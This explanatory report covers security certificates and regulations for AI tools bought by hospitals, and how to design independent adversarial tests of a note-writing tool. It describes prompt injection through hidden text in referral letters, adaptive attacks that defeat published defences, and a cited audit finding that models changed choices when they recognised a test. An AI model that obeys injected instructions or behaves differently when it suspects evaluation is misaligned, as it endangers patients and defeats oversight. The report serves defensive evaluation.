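A certificate is useful only if people keep doing what the auditor saw them do. To study what makes employees willing to follow certified rules, Danylak, Lins and Sunyaev (*The Role of Employees' Threat Appraisal in Security Certification Compliance*, 2025) asked 437 full-time US employees to imagine working for a cloud company with an ISO 27001 certificate. They told some participants that breaking the rules was very likely to cause a serious security breach and others that it was unlikely to, and they varied the stated risk of losing customers in the same way. The participants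 then read about Jamie, who shares a password with a coworker to save the company time and money, and reported whether they would follow the rules themselves.

Inconvenience had the largest effect, making people less willing to follow the rules. People who were more afraid of the consequences were more willing, but only about a fifth of those who explained their fear mentioned harm to the company. Many worried about losing their job or disliked breaking rules. Stronger beliefs about the danger of a breach raised fear a little but had no direct effect on willingness.

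The researchers expected the threat of losing customers to increase willingness to comply, but it was associated with slightly lower willingness. This would be a problem for hospitals, because they get vendors to seek certification by threatening to buy elsewhere. But the finding is too weak to act on. The simple correlation between the two was almost zero (0.01), and the negative effect appeared only when the statistical model controlled for other factors. Danylak and colleagues warn against reading much into the result before someone repeats the study.

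The experiment also measured what people said they would do in an imaginary situation, and its model explained only about a quarter of the differences between participants. The results suggest that employees may skip a certified practice if it gets in their way, but the experiment does not show how often this happens at certified companies or whether those companies have fewer breaches.

Danylak and colleagues cite Equifax, the US credit-reporting company, which had an ISO 27001 certificate when attackers broke in during 2017. The standard required certified companies to watch for newly discovered weaknesses and deal with them, but Equifax employees had failed to patch a known flaw. The breach exposed the personal data of more than 147.9 million people. Danylak and colleagues add that Equifax subsidiaries had relied on the certificate and failed to carry out proper security reviews of their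 own.

The Equifax breach is a good warning to buyers who stop checking a vendor's security once they see a certificate, but one case is little evidence about certificates in general. Danylak and colleagues do not say which parts of Equifax the certificate covered. If it covered the system the attackers entered, staff had not kept up a certified practice; otherwise, the subsidiaries had misread the certificate's scope. The breach also supports part of the case for audits, since the attackers used the sort of ordinary flaw that audits are meant to catch.

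### The Delve allegations

Delve is a start-up that sells software for preparing for audits. It collects evidence from its customers and passes it to accounting firms, which many customers choose from Delve's network. In March 2026 the anonymous writer DeepDelver, working with other customers, accused Delve of faking compliance. According to DeepDelver, Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions, the firms signed them with little or no checking, and customers could adopt ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened.

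The main evidence is a leaked set of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 of which contain the same oddly worded sentence about endpoint security. DeepDelver found the same tests and conclusions in all 259 Type II reports in the set.

Delve denies the charge in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. The company says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports. It attributes the shared wording to standard sets of controls and to templates that auditors provide, and describes the board minutes as starting points for customers to edit.

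Templates could reasonably explain the repeated sentence, since many small software companies run on similar systems and could easily adopt the same controls, but they don't explain the repeated findings well. In all 259 Type II reports, the auditor concluded that the company had no security incidents, no significant changes to roles and no departing customers during the period. The conclusion about incidents is missing the same word each time. These findings could easily be true of one small company over three months, but they are very unlikely to be true of all 259.

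In an email that DeepDelver reproduces, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the leaked files drafts, so the final reports may have been different. But DeepDelver found drafts that contained test results before the customer had described its system. If that is right, somebody wrote the results before an auditor could have known them. Delve also says that customers receive a draft before the auditors test anything, though it does not say that those drafts contain results. The final reports and the auditors' working papers would settle the question.

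In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik later apologised to customers for the inconvenience and wrote that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. Delve offered free repeat audits and penetration tests, removed some audit firms from its network and stopped automation that interacted with the auditors' work. He also maintained that the accuser was an attacker who had bought the product under false pretences and stolen the data. Stolen data could still be accurate, so this does not explain the identical findings.

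Delve and its early backer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, parted ways in April, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that several customers moved to rival companies. The central allegation remains in dispute. Kaushik apologized without conceding that any report was false, and the departures do not show whether auditors tested the controls.

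The AICPA tightened its checks on accounting firms in May, without naming Delve. Under its peer review programme, accountants inspect samples of another firm's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that firms breach professional standards if their reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because they didn't adapt their work to each client. The AICPA told reviewers that checking one report is often not enough to detect this. If they see warning signs, such as an unreasonably fast audit, they may compare several reports from the same firm, often about five.

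A hospital has the same difficulty, because a copied report can look normal until someone compares it with another. A large hospital group may have several reports from one accounting firm on file to compare. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, suggests checks that need only one report, including the auditor's standing with the AICPA, any business ties it has to the compliance platform, and how many clients it audits in a year.

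### False reports and true reports on the wrong subject

If the allegations are true, hundreds of companies hold reports in which an auditor vouches for tests that nobody ran. Those companies may still be secure. Scape, a Delve customer, argued in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls exist independently of Delve and that only their verification was in question. That may well be true, but a buyer would have only Scape's word for it, as they would without an audit.

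Better auditing can deal with false reports. HITRUST's central review makes them harder to produce, peer reviewers can look for copied work, and a second auditor can repeat the tests.

Tarnwell's report is accurate. Its auditor picked 25 departing employees and found two late closures. But the hospital would be wrong to treat the report as evidence about the model, which the auditor never examined. A more careful firm auditing the same controls might find a third late closure, but it would still have no reason to give the tool a letter with hidden text.

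## Certificates and regulations that address AI security

Several organisations now issue security certificates written for AI, and some medical-device, privacy and AI laws also apply to products that hospitals buy. A buyer can compare these certificates and laws by whether they require someone to attack the system, whether the vendor must show buyers the result, and whether the result must reach a stated level. If only a test is required, a vendor can comply even if the system does badly and buyers never see the result.

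### HITRUST's AI security certificate

HITRUST launched its AI security certificate in November 2024. A vendor receives an ai1 if it adds the certificate to an e1 or i1 assessment, and an ai2 if it adds it to an r2. Only companies that provide a working AI system can apply. The examples of providers in HITRUST's specification include a software company that sends text to OpenAI's GPT-4o and does no training of its own, so Tarnwell could apply. The hospital could not obtain the certificate on Tarnwell's behalf.

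The specification lists 13 threats, including all four attacks this report distinguishes. It covers training-data leakage mainly under the name "model inversion". The other threats include model theft, tampered components from suppliers, and "excessive agency", which means giving a language model more power to act than it needs.

The number of requirements depends on the type of AI. A system built on hand-written rules, such as a dosing calculator, must meet 27. A predictive model must meet 36 to 40, and a generative one 41 to 44, depending on whether the vendor used confidential data and whether the model is a trade secret. Of the 44, seven cover access to the system and its data, six cover how the vendor develops the system, three cover filtering of data, inputs and outputs, and one requires security testing.

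Several of these requirements would help with the referral letter that fooled Tarnwell's tool. The vendor has to limit what a generative model can access, log the system's inputs and outputs, and review the "model card", a developer's description of how it built and tested a model. A model card may include information about the training data, which Tarnwell's SOC 2 and r2 reports did not cover.

The HITRUST certificate covers only security. HITRUST lists AI safety, which it defines as making sure the system does not harm individuals, as a separate risk. The certificate also does not cover the people who use the system, so an assessor would not ask whether physicians read Tarnwell's drafts before signing them.

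HITRUST's assessment had 44 AI-specific requirements under version 11.4 of its framework. Catugal (2026), in *HITRUST adds AI security tools & third-party risk updates*, reports that it now has 55 and that version 11.9 extends the framework's coverage of agents. Two vendors with the same certificate may therefore have faced different requirements, so a buyer should check which version the assessor used.

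### What the red-teaming requirement demands

The testing requirement has the reference number 07.06hAISecOrganizational.1. HITRUST's text requires the vendor to carry out security assessments of the AI system, such as red teaming or penetration testing, on three occasions:

- before it deploys a new model
- before it deploys new or significantly changed infrastructure, such as a different cloud AI platform
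- at least once a year after that

The vendor must then take whatever steps it considers necessary based on the results. The published wording is from version 11.4 and HITRUST labels it a draft, so the current wording may differ. The framework is free to download, and a buyer should read the requirement in the version named on the vendor's certificate.

This is an advance on the general audits. A SOC 2 auditor checks for prompt injection tests only if the vendor has chosen to promise them, whereas every vendor with an ai1 or ai2 faces this requirement. A vendor also cannot "inherit" it from a supplier. HITRUST allows full or partial inheritance for 25 of the 44 requirements, but it holds the vendor and its model supplier separately responsible for testing. Tarnwell could not rely only on its model supplier's tests, which is sensible because the supplier has never seen Tarnwell's instructions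 to the model or its connection to the EHR.

The wording still gives the vendor a lot of discretion. The vendor may use its own staff as testers. The assessment must include "consideration of" AI-specific threats, and the text's two examples are poisoning and model inversion. Prompt injection is on HITRUST's list of threats, and a separate requirement is that vendors identify the threats relevant to their system at least twice a year, so a competent vendor of a note-writing tool would test for it. But the testing requirement does not specify how many attacks to try or how skilled the attacker should be.

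A HITRUST assessor reviews the vendor's security reports and does not attack the system. In HITRUST's example procedure, the assessor samples the reports and confirms that the assessments took place at least yearly and before new models went live, and that the vendor acted on the results. Auditors use the same method to check departing employees' accounts.

Suppose Tarnwell's engineers give the tool 200 letters with hidden text, and 60 of them change the draft note. Tarnwell adds a filter and repeats the test, and 40 letters still change the note. Its managers accept the remaining risk because a physician signs every note. The assessor finds a dated report, a new filter and a signed decision, and could reasonably mark the requirement as met. A competitor would get the same mark if only 2 of the 200 letters changed its tool's draft notes.

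It is also unclear from the published wording whether Tarnwell had to test the model its supplier switched to in August. Tarnwell has to test before deploying a new model, but it did not deploy this one, and it could not test in advance if the supplier gave no notice. It would have to test at the next yearly assessment regardless, but that could be many months later.

HITRUST also needs assessors who understand these tests. In 2024, a working group of its assessors recommended that teams have experience of assessing AI systems. Because the field was new, the group suggested that a team without that experience could file a letter explaining how it had made up for the gap, for example through training. The group did not recommend any professional qualification in AI. An assessor who has never attacked a model can confirm that a test took place but may not notice that it was weak.

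### How a vendor can pass with weaknesses

Under the rules HITRUST published for the add-on versions, a vendor must average at least 83 across all the AI requirements to earn an ai1 certificate, or 62 for an ai2. These scores do not measure how well a system resists attacks. An ai1 scores only whether the vendor has put each requirement into practice, while an ai2, like the r2, also gives points for policies and procedures.

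As in the r2, averaging can hide weak areas. In an ai1 with 44 requirements, a vendor could score zero on seven and full marks on the other 37, and still average 84. In an ai2, a vendor that skips the optional points earns at most 75 on each requirement, but 37 scores of 75 and seven zeros would still average 63. By arithmetic alone, then, a vendor could score zero on the testing requirement and still be certified. HITRUST might require a corrective plan, and a vendor that never tests would probably be weak elsewhere too, but a buyer who cares about testing should check that requirement's score in the full report.

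An ai1 or ai2 also depends on the underlying assessment. If Tarnwell failed its r2, it could not receive an ai2, even if it met the AI requirements. If it passed the r2 but failed the AI part, HITRUST would still issue the r2 certificate, with a separate "validated only" report on the AI assessment. Tarnwell could then send customers the certificate without the report. A hospital should therefore ask whether the vendor has ever attempted the AI assessment, as well as whether it has the AI certificate.

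An ai1 can exclude a supplier's work, as a SOC 2 report can, but an ai2 cannot. The ai2 lasts two years, and an assessor rechecks a sample of the AI requirements after the first year. HITRUST can withdraw the ai2 at that point and leave the r2 in place.

Since May 2026, vendors have also been able to get the AI certificate alone, as HITRUST's *AI Trust Requires More Than AI Ambition* announced. HITRUST's earlier specification had ruled this out, arguing that nobody can give meaningful assurance about AI security without also considering the application, cloud services and data centre that support the model. That argument still holds. HITRUST's *Robust AI System Security Assurance* says that both routes build on proven security practices, but a hospital offered the standalone certificate should still ask what evidence covers the vendor's ordinary systems.

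The same page tells buyers that HITRUST "proves AI systems are secure in practice", which goes well beyond what an assessor checks. But HITRUST's own specification describes the aim as managing risk rather than achieving absolute security, and says that a vendor can be certified without fully implementing every requirement.

### What the 97% figure measures

HITRUST advertises that its AI certificate covers more than 97% of attack techniques. This does not mean that a certified product stops 97% of attacks, though a hurried buyer could easily read it that way.

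Each quarter, HITRUST checks whether its requirements address the techniques used in real attacks. Its staff collect reports of attacks and match them to two catalogues kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. ATT&CK lists techniques used against ordinary computer systems, and ATLAS lists techniques used against AI. HITRUST (2026) says it added ATLAS to the review in the first quarter of 2026. For the second quarter, HITRUST (2026) reports reviewing 4,926 articles and 435,141 indicators (individual signs of a technique), and concludes that the requirements in the AI certificate have "over 97% coverage of adversarial techniques".

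The 97% therefore describes HITRUST's list of requirements. Prompt injection counts as covered if the list includes input filtering and input filtering is a recognised defence against it. This holds however badly a vendor's filter performs, even if the vendor scored zero for filtering and passed on its average.

HITRUST's *AI Isn't Changing Cyberattacks* reports that phishing was the most common threat that quarter in both the ordinary and the AI-specific data, and that the most prevalent threats were not new attacks native to AI. This supports the sceptical view that familiar attacks cause most of the trouble. It also means that a high coverage figure partly reflects techniques that security standards have addressed for years.

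The ATLAS catalogue also keeps changing. MITRE (2026) reports adding more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques in one project and moving to monthly releases. HITRUST is right to repeat the comparison, because a fixed list of requirements would soon fall behind. But a vendor certified in 2025 met the 2025 requirements, and a 2026 review of the current ones does not update its certificate. HITRUST's *Addressing the AI Security Chasm* similarly warns that a control can work exactly as designed and no longer be enough for the risk.

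### ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Controls Matrix and AIUC-1

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the approach of ISO 27001 to AI and also requires the company to assess how its AI affects people. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, notes that the standard covers many risks besides cybersecurity. This helps a hospital that also cares about bias or accountability.

ISO/IEC 42001 expects a company to define how it will verify and validate its AI systems and which criteria it will use. A vendor might well include adversarial tests, but it could also define validation as checking the accuracy of notes on ordinary visits. HITRUST sells a competing certificate and contrasts it with ISO/IEC 42001, which it describes as governance that shows intent. The comparison is fair on this point because HITRUST's red-teaming requirement is more specific.

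The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix (AICM) divides its controls, 243 in the first version, among the companies in the supply chain. For companies that build applications, the alliance's *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* tells auditors to look for records of red teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists. It also tells them to check whether a SOC 2 or ISO 27001 report included AI-specific risks in its scope, which is good advice for hospitals too. For model suppliers, the *AICM v1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tells auditors to ask whether technical audits such as red teaming are a formal practice and whether the supplier assesses adversarial threats.

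The matrix also covers customers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM v1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* recommends assessments at least once a year and after significant changes, with findings reported to senior management and compliance staff. A hospital could use this to organise its own reviews. But an auditor who looks for a record of a test again confirms only that the test took place, and guidance of this kind sets no maximum attack success rate for a product.

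AIUC-1 has the most extensive testing requirements. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also offers insurance for AI agents, published it in 2025 as a standard for companies that sell agents. Requirement B001 calls for third-party testing of how well the system resists adversarial inputs, including prompt injection. Other requirements call for third-party tests for harmful outputs, invented facts and unsafe use of tools. The certificate lasts a year, and the certified company must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it.

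For Tarnwell, this would mean that outsiders attack the tool four times a year. They would probably test the new model within three months of the August change, even if the supplier told nobody about it. An insurer also has a reason to want honest results, since it may have to pay when an agent fails, though it also earns money from certification. B001 doesn't set a maximum attack success rate, so two certified agents can differ greatly in how often attacks on them succeed, and a hospital learns the rates only if the vendors share them.

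### FDA rules for medical devices

These certificates are voluntary for vendors, but Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is compulsory. It applies to "cyber devices", which are medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Since March 2023, a company applying to sell one has had to give FDA a list of the device's software components and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the sale. It must also supply updates and have processes that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device is secure.

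FDA's guidance on cybersecurity in medical devices recommends particular tests, which the statute does not prescribe. FDA asks for evidence that security features work, tests with malformed inputs, and a penetration test report that states who the testers were, how independent they were of the developers, how long they worked and what they found. The guidance is not legally binding, but in practice a company that omits this evidence needs a good alternative, because FDA can refuse to clear the device.

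FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also covers attacks specific to models, including data poisoning, evasion, data leakage, and model theft or inversion. It recommends that companies explain how their testing addresses such risks. An imaging company following the draft would examine whether small changes to a scan can hide a nodule.

FDA review has an advantage over every certificate above because the test reports are read by an outside reviewer who is not paid by the vendor, as an auditor is, and who can keep the product off the market. But the hospital does not normally see those reports. FDA publishes a short summary of each clearance, which seldom contains much about security, and its guidance recommends that buyers receive the component list and instructions for secure use. "Reasonable assurance" is also a reviewer's judgement about a whole application, and it cannot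 be converted into a rate at which attacks may succeed.

Much of the AI in hospitals is outside these rules. Imaging AI usually counts as a device, but administrative software does not, and note-writing tools generally don't either. A 2016 law also excludes some software that advises clinicians, if it does not analyse images or signals and the clinician can review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA took a more lenient view of such software when it revised its guidance in January 2026.

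That exclusion rests on the idea that a clinician will catch a bad recommendation if they can see the reasons for it. This works less well under attack. If hidden text removes an allergy from the material the tool displays, the clinician can review every reason on the screen and find nothing wrong.

Section 524B also leaves a gap for older devices because it applies only to new applications. A scan-reading product that FDA cleared in 2021 did not have to meet it unless the company later made a change that required a new application, so a hospital should also check when a product was cleared.

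### The HIPAA Security Rule

HIPAA applies to vendors of the note-writing tools that FDA does not regulate, because those vendors handle PHI. The existing Security Rule requires hospitals and their vendors to analyse risks to electronic PHI and to evaluate their safeguards periodically. It does not mention penetration tests or attacks on models. A careful vendor would include prompt injection in its risk analysis, since an injected instruction could expose records, but the rule leaves that decision to the vendor.

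In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed a much more specific version of the HIPAA Security Rule. Hospitals and vendors would have to scan for vulnerabilities at least every six months and run a penetration test at least every twelve. Each vendor would also have to verify in writing to the hospital once a year, based on an expert's analysis, that it had put the required technical safeguards in place. In its explanation of the proposal, the department said that HIPAA protects PHI in AI training data and told organisations to include AI tools in their risk analysis.

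The government's regulatory agenda later gave May 2026 as the target date for a final rule. Unless the department finalises the proposal, it does not oblige vendors to run a yearly penetration test. Hospitals can put the same terms into a contract without waiting for the rule.

Even in its proposed form, the rule would improve ordinary security more than adversarial resilience. A penetration tester could spend a week on Tarnwell's network and login pages without ever giving the tool a letter to process. The hospital would receive a statement that safeguards exist, but not the tester's findings.

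### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws that names attacks on models in its binding text. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. Prompt injection should fall within this wording, although the article does not use the term, because a hidden instruction is an input designed to make a model err.

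Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale, against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that users can expect. On paper, these requirements give a hospital more than any of the certificates do. However, the provider chooses the level and might describe it too vaguely to help. European standards bodies are supposed to specify what the Act means by an "appropriate" level, but their work has run late.

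The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs approval from an outside body, or if it triages emergency patients. A tool that only drafts notes would often fall outside both groups. HITRUST says in its specification that its certificate addresses most of the Act's security requirements to some degree, but that it complements the Act and is not a full assessment of compliance.

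None of this helps a hospital buying a device today, because providers of AI in medical devices do not yet have to comply with Article 15 under either the original or the revised deadlines. The Act originally set a deadline of August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems, including emergency triage, and August 2, 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move these deadlines to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. An American hospital would benefit only indirectly, if a vendor that also sells in Europe shares the same documents.

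### Does mandatory testing close the gap?

HITRUST argues in *Addressing the AI Security Chasm* that independent validation closes the gap between using AI and being able to show that it is secure. There is a strong case for certificates that require testing. Many vendors may never have attacked their own product, and one that has to will find problems it would otherwise have missed. The assessor makes it harder for a vendor to invent a test, and HITRUST's staff review the assessor's work. A buyer with no security team gets some benefit from this without reading any reports.

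The objection is that the certificate shows that testing took place but doesn't disclose the results. Tarnwell and its competitor receive identical certificates, although 40 attacks succeeded against Tarnwell's system and only 2 against the competitor's. The vendor also controls much of the test, and an easy test is cheaper and produces a report with fewer failures.

Vendors rarely publish reports from ordinary penetration tests. Buyers accept a letter saying that a test took place and the vendor fixed the serious findings, and nobody demands a maximum success rate for attacks. This works because a programmer can usually remove an ordinary flaw, so a buyer who knows the flaws were fixed knows most of what matters. Defences against prompt injection usually only make attacks less likely to succeed, so a buyer who hears that the vendor "took appropriate measures" still doesn't know whether one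 hidden instruction in five gets through or one in a thousand.

Publishing a detailed test report could help an attacker, especially if it includes the wording that worked. A single maximum attack success rate would also be hard to set, since figures such as Lee and colleagues' 94% depend heavily on the design of the test. If a certifying body required a rate below 5%, vendors would have an incentive to choose weak attacks, and a vendor that hired a skilled attacker could fail while a less careful one passed. A threshold makes sense only once the attacks, the number of attempts and the definition of harm are fixed.

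These are good arguments against publishing everything and against one universal pass mark, but weak ones against showing a hospital a test summary under a confidentiality agreement. The vendor can leave out the wording of the attacks and still state who attacked the system, what they tried, how often they succeeded and which version they tested. Catugal describes a new HITRUST service that delivers similar documents, watermarked certification reports, directly to the recipient, though it doesn't carry the vendor's test results.

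The objection is right about what the buyer learns, but mandatory testing does improve on an audit that doesn't cover the model, as HITRUST argues. A hospital gets more from an ai2 certification than from an r2 alone, and more still if it asks for the test report that the ai2 requires.

| Scheme | Does it require a test against AI attacks? | Must the buyer see the result? | Must the result reach a stated level? |
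|---|---|---|---|
| HITRUST ai1 and ai2 | Yes, yearly and before a new model, but the vendor's own staff may do it | No | No, the pass mark is an average score for controls |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not specifically; the company defines its own checks | No | Only criteria the company sets |
| AI Controls Matrix | Auditors look for records of independent tests | No | No |
| AIUC-1 | Yes, by outsiders, at least every three months | Only if the vendor shares it | No maximum attack success rate |
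| FDA section 524B and guidance | Recommended, for medical devices only | No, but FDA sees it | "Reasonable assurance", as FDA judges it |
| HIPAA Security Rule, existing | No | No | No |
| HIPAA Security Rule, 2025 proposal | Yearly penetration test, with no mention of attacks on models | No, only a yearly verification of safeguards | No |
| EU AI Act, once it applies | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes, as a stated level in the instructions for use | An "appropriate" level, with thresholds the provider sets |

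## Independent adversarial testing of a vendor's model

A vendor that meets HITRUST's testing requirement has a report on attacks against its AI, but a hospital that obtains the report still has to judge how good the test was. A low attack success rate may mean that the tool is resilient or only that the attackers were weak, and the hospital can tell which only from the details of the test.

### A review from start to finish

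Suppose several of Tarnwell's hospital customers ask for an independent test of its note-writing tool. The testers first meet Tarnwell's engineers and a physician from one of the hospitals to agree on who might attack the tool and what would count as harm. The tool reads letters from outside the hospital, so the attacker could be anyone able to get a letter into a patient's record. They agree on four harms: a draft note that omits a recorded allergy, a changed dose, an order the physician didn't ask for, and text from another patient's record. Without this agreement, Tarnwell could later dismiss a missing allergy as an ordinary error, and the testers could count any odd sentence as a successful attack.

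Tarnwell then sets up a copy of the product with invented patients, so that the test puts no PHI at risk. The testers record the model's exact version, Tarnwell's instructions to it, the filter settings and what the tool may do in the EHR. Nobody changes these during a round of attacks. Because the model supplier could replace the model without notice, the testers also repeat their first few attacks at the end and check that the tool responds much as it did before.

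The parties also have to agree on how much the testers may know. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels of access: complete knowledge of the model's internal settings, its answers with their probabilities, or its answers alone. Tarnwell rents its model, so its testers see only answers. Tarnwell can still explain its defences to them, as the paper recommends. In the paper's tests, an automated attack on a defence called MELON succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge. Security researchers usually assume that attackers know how a system works, because those details may not stay secret.

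The testers begin with known attacks from earlier research, which take little time and expose the worst weaknesses. They then act as adaptive attackers by sending a letter, studying the draft note, revising the letter and trying again. Software can do much of this work, while people try ideas that the software misses.

The testers should also attack a copy of the tool with its defences switched off. If they can't break that copy either, their failure to break the full product is poor evidence that it is safe. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a way of training agents to resist prompt injection, describes a similar problem. The software running its automated adaptive attack got no feedback that would help it improve, and the paper leaves the result out of its claims because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

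Someone then has to decide which attacks succeeded. Software can grade thousands of drafts, but Nasr and colleagues warn that automatic graders are also models and can be unreliable. They therefore checked their attacks by hand. At Tarnwell, a pharmacist reads every draft that the grading software flags and a random sample of the rest. The testers also run 300 letters with no hidden instructions, and the tool makes one harmful error. In the first round of attacks, it makes 27 harmful errors in 300 letters, far more than ordinary mistakes could explain.

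Tarnwell rewrites its instructions to the model and limits which records the tool can open. The testers then try 300 new attacks, because repeating the old ones would mainly show whether Tarnwell had dealt with those particular letters. None of the new attacks succeeds.

The testers must also check that the tool still does its job, because a tool that ignored every outside letter would resist all these attacks but be useless. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol that compares how much ordinary work a system completes with and without its defences, and counts how often the system asks the user to approve an action. Frequent requests are a nuisance, and each one gives an attacker a chance to trick the user into saying yes.

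This review produces a success rate for attacks as well as the list of flaws that an ordinary penetration test would produce. It also differs from an accuracy study, which measures how the tool performs on typical visits. A tool that handles 9,990 of 10,000 ordinary letters correctly would do very well in an accuracy study, but an attacker who worked out what the other ten had in common could send that kind of letter every time.

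### What the report needs to contain

A hospital needs the details below, not just a letter confirming that a test took place. They are shown as they might appear in Tarnwell's report.

| Item | Tarnwell's report | Why the hospital needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The tool and model in use in November 2026 | The result may not hold for any other version |
| Configuration | Filter on; the tool can open only the current patient's record and cannot place orders | A hospital with looser settings has a different risk |
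| Attacker's access | Answers only, with a full description of the defences | Attackers who know less usually succeed less often |
| Attacker's effort | Three people for ten days, plus automated attacks | A short or unskilled test can produce a low rate |
| Attempts | 300 in each round, each with a different letter | Few attempts leave a lot of uncertainty |
| Success rate | First round: 27 of 300, or 9% (95% interval 6% to 13%). After repairs: 0 of 300 (95% upper bound 1%) | The hospital can see both the result and its precision |
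| Unrepaired findings | Hidden text can still make the tool return a blank draft | Staff may need to work around the weakness |
| Payment | Tarnwell paid; the hospitals chose the firm | The hospital can judge the tester's incentives |

The blank drafts were not on the agreed list of harms, so the testers did not count them as successful attacks. They still belong in the report, because a clinic that relies on the tool would be affected if it stopped producing notes.

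### What no successes in 300 attempts means

A result of 0 out of 300 doesn't show that the true success rate is zero. If each attack had a 1% chance of working, the chance that all 300 would fail is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A clean result would be even less likely at higher rates. To find the 95% upper bound, a statistician looks for the rate p at which a clean result would have exactly a 5% chance:

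(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 1%

A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of attempts.

If each attempt has a one per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Extra attempts may also take little effort. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an attacker who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes and waits for AI agents to summarise it.

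| Attempts with no success | 95% upper bound per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 tries, if the true rate is at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5% |

The true rate may be well below the bound, so the last column is a cautious estimate. It also shows how much testing a strong claim requires. Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts failed to extract a secret from an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6. Willison thinks developers' efforts to train models against injection are working, but still advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage.

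These calculations assume that the attempts are independent, which is often false. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against Claude Opus 5 in a coding product, and none succeeded. If all 720 runs were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.4%. But ten runs of the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so a cautious analyst would count only the 72 scenarios, which raises the bound to about 4%.

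The researcher who writes as wunderwuzzi then built a new attack on the same product, and it succeeded in 60% to 80% of a small number of runs. The bounds could still be correct, because they apply to attacks like the ones Trajectory Labs tried, and wunderwuzzi's was different. Running the original 72 scenarios a thousand times each would have made the estimate more precise but no better at predicting the new attack.

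Tarnwell's 1% has the same limitation. It applies to the kind of letters these testers would write, and no formula can extend it to an attacker with a better idea. An adaptive attacker's 100 tries also would not be independent, since each failure could help the attacker improve the next letter.

Repeated attempts can also succeed less often than the formula predicts. VentureBeat reports that in one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, ten of them would produce at least one success about 86% of the time. The measured rate was only 78.6% even after 200 attempts, probably because some scenarios were easy to attack and in others every attempt failed. A good report therefore gives the measured success rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts, so that the hospital doesn't have to calculate them from a single figure.

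A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits in which 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 contained signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. These audits examined general behaviour, not resistance to prompt injection. cheema also complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. Tarnwell's testers can reduce the problem by making their letters and invented patients realistic.

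### Why fixed test sets flatter defences

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of published attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get past a model's safety rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, the rates rose above 90% for most of the defences.

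Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, emphasise the user's request so that other text is less likely to distract the model. Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with an adaptive one. The team also tested four detectors, which are separate programs that scan text for attacks. PIGuard did best, but attacks still got past it 71% of the time.

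A defence can do well on a fixed list of attacks because its developers knew the list or trained the model on similar examples. A real attacker has no reason to stick to that list. If Tarnwell's engineers download a public set of injections and block 99% of them, the hospital learns that the tool resists old attacks. That is useful, but it shows much less than people might assume from the 99% figure.

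People also found weaknesses that software missed. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and compared the results with an automated attack on a selected subset of scenarios. The automated attack succeeded in 69% of these scenarios, and the participants succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the participants because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. Three testers working for ten days should not be expected to find as many weaknesses as several hundred people.

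The 90% figures don't measure an ordinary criminal's chance of success. The team chose the attack it thought most likely to work against each defence, allowed itself a lot of computing power, and in some tests let the attacking software see the detector's score for how suspicious an input looked. It also used different benchmarks for different defences, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences. None of the benchmarks was clinical. The results still show that the original near-zero figures were poor evidence of security, which was the paper's main claim.

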